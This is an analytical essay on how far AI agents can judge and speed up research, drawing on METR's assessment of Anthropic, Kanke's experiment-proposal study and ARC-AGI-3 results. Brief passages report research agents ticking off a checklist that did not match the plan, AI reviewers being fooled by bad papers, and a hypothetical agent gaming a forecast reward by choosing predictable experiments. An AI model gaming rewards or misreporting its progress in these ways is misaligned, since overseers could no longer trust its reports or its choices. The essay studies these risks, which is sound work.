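These papers do not yet show the early expertise in judging evidence that the science-first path predicts. Kirgis and some of his colleagues had earlier asked a similar agent, running the older Claude Opus 4.6, to build an iPhone app, and it built and released one on its own. A weaker model than the one that failed at research had therefore completed a piece of ordinary commercial work. This is only one app, though, and software is the kind of ordinary work that suits agents best.

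Many of the agents' mistakes would also cause problems in an office job. The agents forgot instructions after a few days, left a job unfinished with budget unspent, and ticked off a checklist that did not cover the plan. If weaknesses like these are what limit agents in research, fixing them should also make agents better at ordinary jobs, which favours the generality-first path.

Developers might instead find a way to train research judgement directly. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations recognised many of the faults that the agents failed to fix. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if a reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could use it in reinforcement learning to make rapid progress. An agent could then learn to do research well while remaining poor at office work. But both papers in that test were bad, so it isn't clear whether the reviewers could tell good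 research from bad or would have rejected any paper they were given.

A reviewer that can be fooled would also reward papers like BadScientist's. Reviewers that rerun the code would be harder to fool, but each review would cost more. They could tell whether an experiment gave the reported result, but the agents would still need another way to learn whether the question was worth asking.

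## Choosing questions and predicting results

An agent can run experiments flawlessly and still choose ones that aren't worth running. Suppose a laboratory has the budget for 20 experiments. One agent makes no mistakes but picks only four worthwhile experiments, yielding four useful results. Another makes mistakes in a quarter of its experiments but picks twelve worthwhile ones, so the laboratory can expect nine useful results. A test that gave both agents the same experiments would rank the first one higher.

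AI companies seem to have left the choice of research questions to people. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

### 415 small experiments

Kanke gave six leading models seven papers on language technology. All seven first appeared in August or September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for the models to find and repeat. Each model worked on each paper once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments to show whether a direction deserved a larger study.

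Before any experiment ran, the agent had to name a measurement and a threshold for each one, give the probability that the result would pass the threshold, and rank the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A separate AI agent then attempted all the experiments, with up to 45 minutes on one advanced chip for each. Attempting all of them is the study's main strength, because researchers normally run only the experiments they prefer and never learn whether the others were better.

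The models proposed 415 experiments, and all but three produced a result. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new. "Sound" means that the experiment was valid and followed its plan, and "new" means that two AI models searching the literature found no close earlier work. Only 73 of the 194 were also non-obvious, meaning that they went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. The table counts all non-obvious experiments, whether or not they were also sound, valuable and new.

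| Model | Experiments proposed | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and non-obvious | Passed the agent's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 | 29% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 | 38% |

Most of the proposals were cautious. About 66% extended the original paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. Each model had listed ten obvious follow-ups to each paper, and 44% of the proposed experiments matched something on those lists. For one paper, all four larger models, whether working alone or as a team, began with the same check of the same argument.

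The pass rates in the last column partly depend on how strict a test each agent set. In one case, four plans tested nearly the same idea, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three plans required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests than the other models, so their low pass rates don't mean their ideas were worse.

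### Rankings and forecasts

In 38% of cases, the experiment that an agent ranked first was the one the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment that the agent wrote down first would have worked about as well, since the top-ranked experiment did better by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write down their most obvious idea first, and in 47% of cases they also ranked it first.

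Even the agents' advantage over a random pick may overstate their judgement. The auditors ranked the experiments after seeing the results, and they favoured those that had passed their thresholds. The agents' first choices passed more often than their last choices (47% against 29%), so agents and auditors may have agreed partly because both preferred safe experiments.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The agents scored 0.192. A forecaster who knew only the pass rate of experiments on the other six papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict results.

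The averages combine very different scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 on its own experiments, of which only 20% passed. Always answering 20% would have scored 0.16, so Astra's forecasts were clearly informative. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

Searching the literature and designing the experiments didn't measurably improve the agents' forecasts of the results. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five plans was about as accurate. One possible reason is that each plan had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so the plans contained most of what the first agent had learned.

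Only AI models judged quality in this study, and two of the three auditors were also among the six models under test. Kanke cites other research that found language models strongly biased towards approving research proposals, so 194 may be too high. The study also had no human comparison group, and researchers asked to propose five quick experiments from a new paper might well write down the obvious ones too.

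### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In a blind comparison by Chenglei Si and colleagues, more than 100 researchers in language technology rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from experts, though slightly less feasible. Kanke and *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* both report that the AI ideas lost their advantage when researchers later carried out ideas from both groups.

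An idea may seem original only because experts saw that it wouldn't work and never tried it. A reviewer who reads only the proposal may miss the problem, which is a reason to distrust novelty scores for untested ideas, including those from AI reviewers. But losing an advantage doesn't mean falling behind, and the first of the two studies dates from 2024, so its model was much weaker than current ones.

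Choosing between proposals is a separate skill from writing them. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

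With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing. The score also measures agreement with human preferences, and experienced researchers can share a mistaken view of what is promising. A model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right, but the only way to find out would be to carry out both proposals.

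### METR's tests of judgement

METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which lengthened its time horizons, also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

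The first task is close to real AI research. Someone designing an evaluation has to decide which ability is worth measuring and anticipate how a model could get a high score without having that ability. The judges design evaluations for a living. They may have strict standards or prefer their own style of evaluation, but they are much harder to impress with fluent writing than an AI reviewer is.

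Despite the "none useful" finding, METR reports that newer models are better at evaluation design. It describes models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are compatible if a design can be minimally acceptable without being one METR would want to use.

The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* explains how a strict standard can hide improvement. If each generation of models produces better ideas that still need major changes, a person who only accepts or rejects them will see only failures. For example, if the quality of the ideas rises from 2 out of 10 to 6 and the person accepts nothing below 7, the acceptance rate stays at zero. A small further improvement could then raise it quickly.

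METR's comparison is the most direct evidence that research judgement is improving, but it is limited to two verbal ratings on one kind of task, with no scale to measure the difference between them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

### An agent that sets its own question

In these tests, people supplied a paper, a set of proposals or a task. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* describes an agent that started with only a broad research area, and its 13 development runs show what agents choose with little guidance. In the first run, the agent did not even have an area. It considered two questions, chose a classical probability problem and finished after about 12 minutes of the three hours available.

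Later runs limited the agent to computer science. In one, 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. Its instructions put similar limits on its own resources, so it seems to have taken its topics from its working conditions. Many of the candidates also repeated questions from the previous run, which the agent could not see. A model given the same starting point tends to produce similar questions, so a thousand copies may produce far fewer than a thousand different ones.

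The final version used a detailed procedure to push the agent away from its first thoughts:

1. The agent writes down the first three questions that come to mind, and can give them no more than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It lists at least six technologies that became possible around 2024 or later, works out what each one newly allows, and looks for people outside computer science who could use it.
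3. It writes at least twelve questions and drops or revises those whose answers follow from definitions or that it can't check against public data.
4. A different model criticises the best five, and the agent then makes the final choice.

The cap on first thoughts addresses the habit Kanke observed of writing down the obvious experiment first and then ranking it first. Over five final runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields outside computing. In every run, the critic's comments led the agent to change how it would compare or measure something.

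A person wrote this 2,400-word procedure (approximate length) after watching the agent choose badly. It contains a good deal of research judgement, such as the warning against questions that are true by definition, and the agent followed it without further help. Instructions can evidently prevent some bad choices. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop level, but ratings from AI reviewers are weak evidence that instructions lead to good choices.

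### One general ability or many separate skills

How research judgement bears on the two orderings depends on whether it is one general ability or can be trained separately in each field. If it is general, a model that learned to recognise a promising experiment would also be better at deciding which customer complaint needs attention or which part of a contract is risky. AI would then reach expert research judgement at about the time it could do most ordinary work, as expected on the generality-first path. If judgement can be trained separately, developers could train it first for AI research, where they have the most to gain, and leave office work for later.

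The weaknesses in these tests span quite different subjects. Models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments and AI safety proposals, and the evaluations they designed were not useful to METR. A missing general ability would explain this, but the models may instead have had little suitable practice, because developers have no automatic score for any of these tasks.

The differences between models in Kanke's study suggest that judgement depends on more than general ability. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed about as many sound, valuable and new experiments as the two larger Claude models. Yet 60% of the OpenAI models' experiments went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way, compared with about 13% for the Claude models. The models' rankings also agreed more with those of other models from the same company. Each company's training seems to shape which experiments its models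 prefer.

Model size also matters. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, proposed few non-obvious experiments. Proposing unusual experiments doesn't necessarily show good judgement, since the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments than for those of Astra and Sol. The differences among the six models show that training can change research judgement, but they can't be used to measure how fast it is improving, because all six were in use in October 2026.

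Training a model to predict which experiments will work looks affordable in AI research. Based on Kanke's average costs, proposing and running all 415 experiments cost about $1,600, or $4 each, before any auditing. At that price, a company could run 100,000 experiments for about $400,000 and train a model on which ones worked. Researchers have already begun to train models on the results of large batches of ideas. Biologists can't do the same when each test takes months, so this kind of training would make the science-first path more likely for AI research but not for science as a whole.

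Cheap experiments also make judgement less necessary. If experiments cost $4 each, a company could run all five of an agent's proposals instead of relying on its ranking, just as AlphaEvolve can work despite thousands of bad suggestions. Good choices are most valuable for very large training runs, which are so expensive that there are few examples to learn from.

A reward for accurate forecasts could make an agent choose worse experiments. If the agent is rightly 95% sure of an experiment's result, it can expect a Brier score of about 0.05, where lower is better. If it rightly considers the result a coin toss, it can expect 0.25. The second experiment usually teaches a researcher more, but the agent would earn more reward by choosing the first. Developers could avoid this by having the agent forecast experiments that someone else chose. But it may not become clear which results matter until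 other researchers have spent years building on them.

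## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

An agent that chooses poor experiments can still save time for a researcher who chooses good ones. AI companies are a good place to look for this effect because their staff work mostly on computers and use the strongest models first. The most detailed outside look at one of them is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI.

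### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR's staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal records that outsiders almost never see. According to the blog thezvi, these included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, the computing power used in each area, the number of staff, and spending on AI agents. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

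In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but thought publishing the details would give rivals a roadmap. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his reply, in which he also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

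Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. One reason to give it some weight is that METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration. As an AI company grows, further progress usually gets harder, so even a steady pace takes increasing effort. But the evidence did not persuade everyone on the team, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

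### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

The part of the argument that outsiders can follow uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the later rate, the models gain about as much in one year as they did in two years at the earlier rate.

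Unreleased models made a large difference to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR could place each one on the same timeline as the public models by using the date when most of Anthropic's employees gained access to it. These newer models make a lasting change in Anthropic's pace more likely. With only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made one unusual jump, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old pace.

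The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. If a model goes from solving 60% of a set of tasks to solving 80%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks were, which nobody can measure directly. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

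Including models from all developers also lowered METR's estimate of the acceleration, to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the 1.9 figure partly reflects a low starting point. The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a related objection, that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that starts behind can gain quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work.

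METR based its overall figure of about two on the redacted evidence as well as the index. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It limited the claim to well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caveat that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much. So even an accurate estimate would not show whether Anthropic's models were getting better at research judgement faster than before.

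### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had begun increasing its training compute (the computing power used to train models) faster than before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

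Taken literally, METR's central figures imply that AI alone would have made Anthropic slightly less than twice as fast. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. With the same 80% share, AI would have raised the pace to 1.24 if the total acceleration were 1.3, and to 2.6 if it were 3. These figures compare Anthropic with an earlier period when it already used AI, so they don't measure how much slower the company would be without AI.

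The 80% is very hard to check because nobody can run a copy of Anthropic without AI for comparison. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. More staff, better data or more computing power for small experiments could still have contributed a lot.

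Employees' estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

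In fact, a 12-fold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose AI speeds up a share *s* of the steps in a project by a factor of 12, measured by the time they used to take, and leaves the rest unchanged. The project as a whole then becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/12)

This equals 2 when *s* is about 0.55. Suppose AI helped with slightly more than half of the old working time, and the rest went to waiting for training runs, discussing results and deciding what to do next. Employees could then feel 12 times as fast at their desks while the company moved only twice as fast. Even if the assisted steps took no time, the overall speedup would be only about 2.2. Real projects are more flexible, because a team can start other experiments while it waits for one to finish.

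The interviews suggest that AI has changed which experiments people bother to run. One researcher said people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try many more. This fits Epoch AI's interviews, in which researchers complained that they had spent most of their time on implementation.

METR heard that the acceleration comes mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone, although there were signs that AI's independent contributions would soon matter more. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This suggests that people at Anthropic still direct the research but complete it faster with AI's help.

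### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic had given more cautious estimates in the months before METR's report. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

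| Estimate | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August, public version | AI's effect on the company's research | Below 2 |
| Anthropic, August, private version | The same | Just below 2, possibly above |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September | Overall speed-up | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, on releasing Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rise in the benchmark index, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
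| METR, November | Rise in the index, including those models | 1.9 |
| METR, November | Improvement on well-specified tasks, from all causes | About 2 |

Comparing the figures this way resolves much of the disagreement. METR's index estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer models. Anthropic's August statement covered only the speedup from AI, while METR's headline figure includes speedup from all causes. If AI were responsible for 80% of a doubling, it would have sped up research by less than a factor of two, as Anthropic said.

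METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The estimate is so close to the threshold that small choices of method can put it on either side. Anthropic acknowledged privately, but not in its public wording, that the speedup might already be above two.

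### What the companies count as automated

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece, so the share will be too high if those models overrate Claude's contribution. The rise is large enough that the way the company works has clearly changed.

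Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year, thezvi reports. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work resembles the work Claude has already taken over. Staff probably hand over the easiest and best-defined projects first, and if so, the last quarter of the work would take much longer to hand over than the first.

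Anthropic had earlier measured delegation differently. In August 2025, it surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). An engineer could delegate a fifth of their tasks and still lead every project, so comparing the two figures can't show how much autonomy grew between the two dates.

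Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The eightfold increase is also about four times METR's estimate of how much faster the models improved.

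OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities under this definition, so the claim is only about carrying out research.

OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests that the intern is unreliable. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that more than half of those successes needed human intervention. If both figures describe the same tasks, agents completed fewer than 18% of them without help. Such an agent can still be very useful to a researcher who can recognise a failure quickly and try again, but a company could not leave it to run a project.

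### Time horizons on real internal work

In its September post, OpenAI also showed how often its agents succeeded on internal tasks of different lengths in each month from January to July. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In November, OpenAI extended its data using a revised method. These data are better evidence about research than most benchmarks because staff actually wanted the tasks done.

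Naam compared these data with the time horizons in METR's tests. METR hasn't measured every recent model at an 80% success rate, so he estimated the missing values from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the 80% horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points. On real tasks, he found 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

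Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some failures result from ambiguous or impossible tasks or broken tools, and are little evidence of the model's ability. However, human researchers must also handle ambiguous requests, so excluding all of these failures would make real work look more like a benchmark than it is.

Part of the gap arises because the people METR times are new to each project. An expert who knows the code may finish up to ten times as fast. Correcting for the full factor of ten would shrink the gaps from 41 and 33 to about 4 and 3. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, real work would then lag the benchmark by about six or seven months, compared with about a year and a half without the correction. Either lag would matter little to a forecast that spans decades, but *AI 2027* and similar forecasts depend on what happens within a year or two.

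More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. If horizons grow more slowly on real work than on benchmarks, real work will fall further behind, and the lag calculated above will be too short.

Four months is a short time to establish this. At METR's rate, the horizon should slightly more than double in that time. Success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, so a doubling is easy to miss. On a curve as flat as the one METR found for Claude Opus 4.5, a doubled horizon would raise the success rate on a 16-minute task only from 80% to about 86%. Researchers who notice that their agents have improved may also give them harder tasks of the same length, and a modest shift could hide the whole improvement. OpenAI could test this by running each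 new model on a fixed sample of old internal tasks.

Even so, Naam's comparison shows that a benchmark horizon is not the same as the length of research task that a company can hand to an agent. His data and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled can both be true, because they measure different things. An agent that reliably completes only 16-minute tasks could still save a researcher hours each day if the researcher splits the work into small pieces and checks each one.

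### Developers outside the AI companies

METR (2026) also surveyed people who use AI in other workplaces. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered its earlier findings of a gap between felt and actual productivity with AI. A first look at respondents' publications also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

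The same doubts apply to surveys within AI companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions' framing could have affected the answers.

Experiments should be more reliable than surveys, but they have become difficult to run as people have come to depend on AI. METR has developers do some of their tasks without AI for comparison. METR (2026) reported in an update that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the experiment now tends to underestimate the benefit. The most enthusiastic users are also likely to be missing from the sample.

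Researchers can avoid this problem by counting what developers produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Releases are an imperfect measure too, since a team might put more improvements into each one, but if so, the download figures give little sign that users noticed.

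Anthropic's figures also show smaller gains the further a measure is from typing code. Employees feel 12 times as fast, engineers merge eight times as much code, and the models improve about twice as quickly. Someone still has to decide which code is worth having, check that it works with everything else, and find out whether it achieved anything. These steps limit the speed of both research and ordinary software development.

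### Faster research under human direction

Under the simple formula above, a company could double the pace of its research while people still made every decision about what to study and when to believe a result, because those decisions take few hours compared with writing code and running experiments. A doubling in pace therefore doesn't mean that AI has automated half of the research. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking much the same point, that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

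A much larger speedup would be stronger evidence of automation, because it would limit how much human time could remain in the process. If a company made progress ten times as fast with the same staff, people could spend at most a tenth as long on each unit of progress as before. They would have to either make all the important choices very quickly or let AI make most of them. If the speed of progress only doubled, people could still work almost as they did before, with better tools.

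A period of AI-assisted research like this one would occur whether AI automates research before or after it reaches general competence. METR's investigation doesn't show which order AI is following, because it covered only research and development, not how far AI had taken over other kinds of work.

Anthropic and OpenAI could supply the missing comparison by measuring how much of the work AI leads in each of their departments. Their sales, finance and legal staff have access to the same models as their researchers. If Claude came to lead most of Anthropic's research but very little of the work in those departments, that would favour the science-first path, especially if the company had tried equally hard to automate both. Similar shares in every department would favour the generality-first path. So far the companies have published detailed figures only for research and coding.

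## Puzzles and games with unstated rules

General competence includes handling new kinds of tasks, such as working out how an unfamiliar machine behaves without a manual. Most tests can't measure this well, because a model's training data may include thousands of similar examples. Some researchers therefore build new puzzles and games without instructions.

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus that François Chollet introduced in 2019. A non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, now runs them. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than to perform well at practised ones. In March 2026 leading models scored below 1% on the newest version, so it was fair to say that AI persistently failed at novel tasks. By November three companies had models that scored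 above 97%.

### A grid puzzle and a maze

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

For example, an ARC-AGI-2 task might have a key in one corner: a red shape with one hole, a blue shape with two and a yellow shape with three. The other shapes in the grid are grey, and in the finished examples each takes the colour of the key shape with the same number of holes. The solver gets no hint that holes matter and has to ignore the shapes' size and outline. More than 400 people with no training tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks and took about five minutes per task on average, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

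In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the rules by acting. One of its games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but a new player sees only a 64×64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and then sees how the grid changes. The player has to work out what the controls do, how the guards and patrols behave, and what counts as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

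Each game has at least six levels. The first is so easy that random key presses sometimes finish it, which gives the player a clue about the goal. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones, and the designers checked that random play could not finish them even in a million actions.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 score measures

An ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people take. About 500 members of the public played the games before launch. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

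*Schema* (2026), a paper on agents for unknown environments, explains that later levels count for more and that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic. If people need *h* actions for a level and the AI needs a larger number *a*, the AI earns (*h*/*a*)² of the credit. An AI that finished every game would score 25% if it always took twice as many actions as people, and 1% if it always took ten times as many.

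Unfinished levels lower the score further. Suppose a game has six levels, weighted 1 to 6. An AI that finished only the first three, using twice as many actions as a human, would score 6/21 × ¼, or about 7%, despite finishing half the levels.

An AI that scored 62.7% could therefore have finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or played as efficiently as people but failed some of the later levels. The score is not the percentage of games it finished.

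ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. The gap between AI and an ordinary person in March was therefore smaller than the gap between 0.5% and 100%, though still very large.

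### From a few per cent to nearly perfect

The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most AI methods scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, until 2024. Progress on its successors was much faster. Leading models scored only a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in spring 2025. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0%.

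Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly, as the table shows. Most of the table's figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November.

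| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.7% |
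| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

The list omits the harness used for each ARC-AGI-3 score. Its entry for GPT-6 is the higher of Astra's two results, so the scores above 97% from October and November probably also come from harnesses with the companies' own memory features. They should not be compared with 62.7%.

High scores are also limited to the strongest models. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can find the rule in a finished set of examples evidently can't always find it by experiment.

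### What the harness adds

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind them after each action. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the model was working out the game from scratch every turn. The oldest moves also dropped out of the record once it grew too long.

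OpenAI changed two settings, both already used in its own products. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of deleting the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. The new score was not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that it has not released. Across different reasoning settings, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's memory features and cost less to run. The amount of reasoning mattered much less once the model had a good memory.

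The lowest of those adapter scores came with reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as a sign that the software contributed more than the reasoning. That is true of the difference between the two harnesses, but the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It helps the model keep track of what it has found out. With reasoning off, the model presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from a better record of the game itself.

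The model still matters a great deal. On the Standard harness, the best score for an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's test, but scored only 38.3% on the public games. Good memory was necessary for a nearly perfect score, but it was not enough for the older model.

Other harnesses supply much more than memory. An early one, built around a few public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. In such a case, some of the ability comes from the people who wrote the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers.

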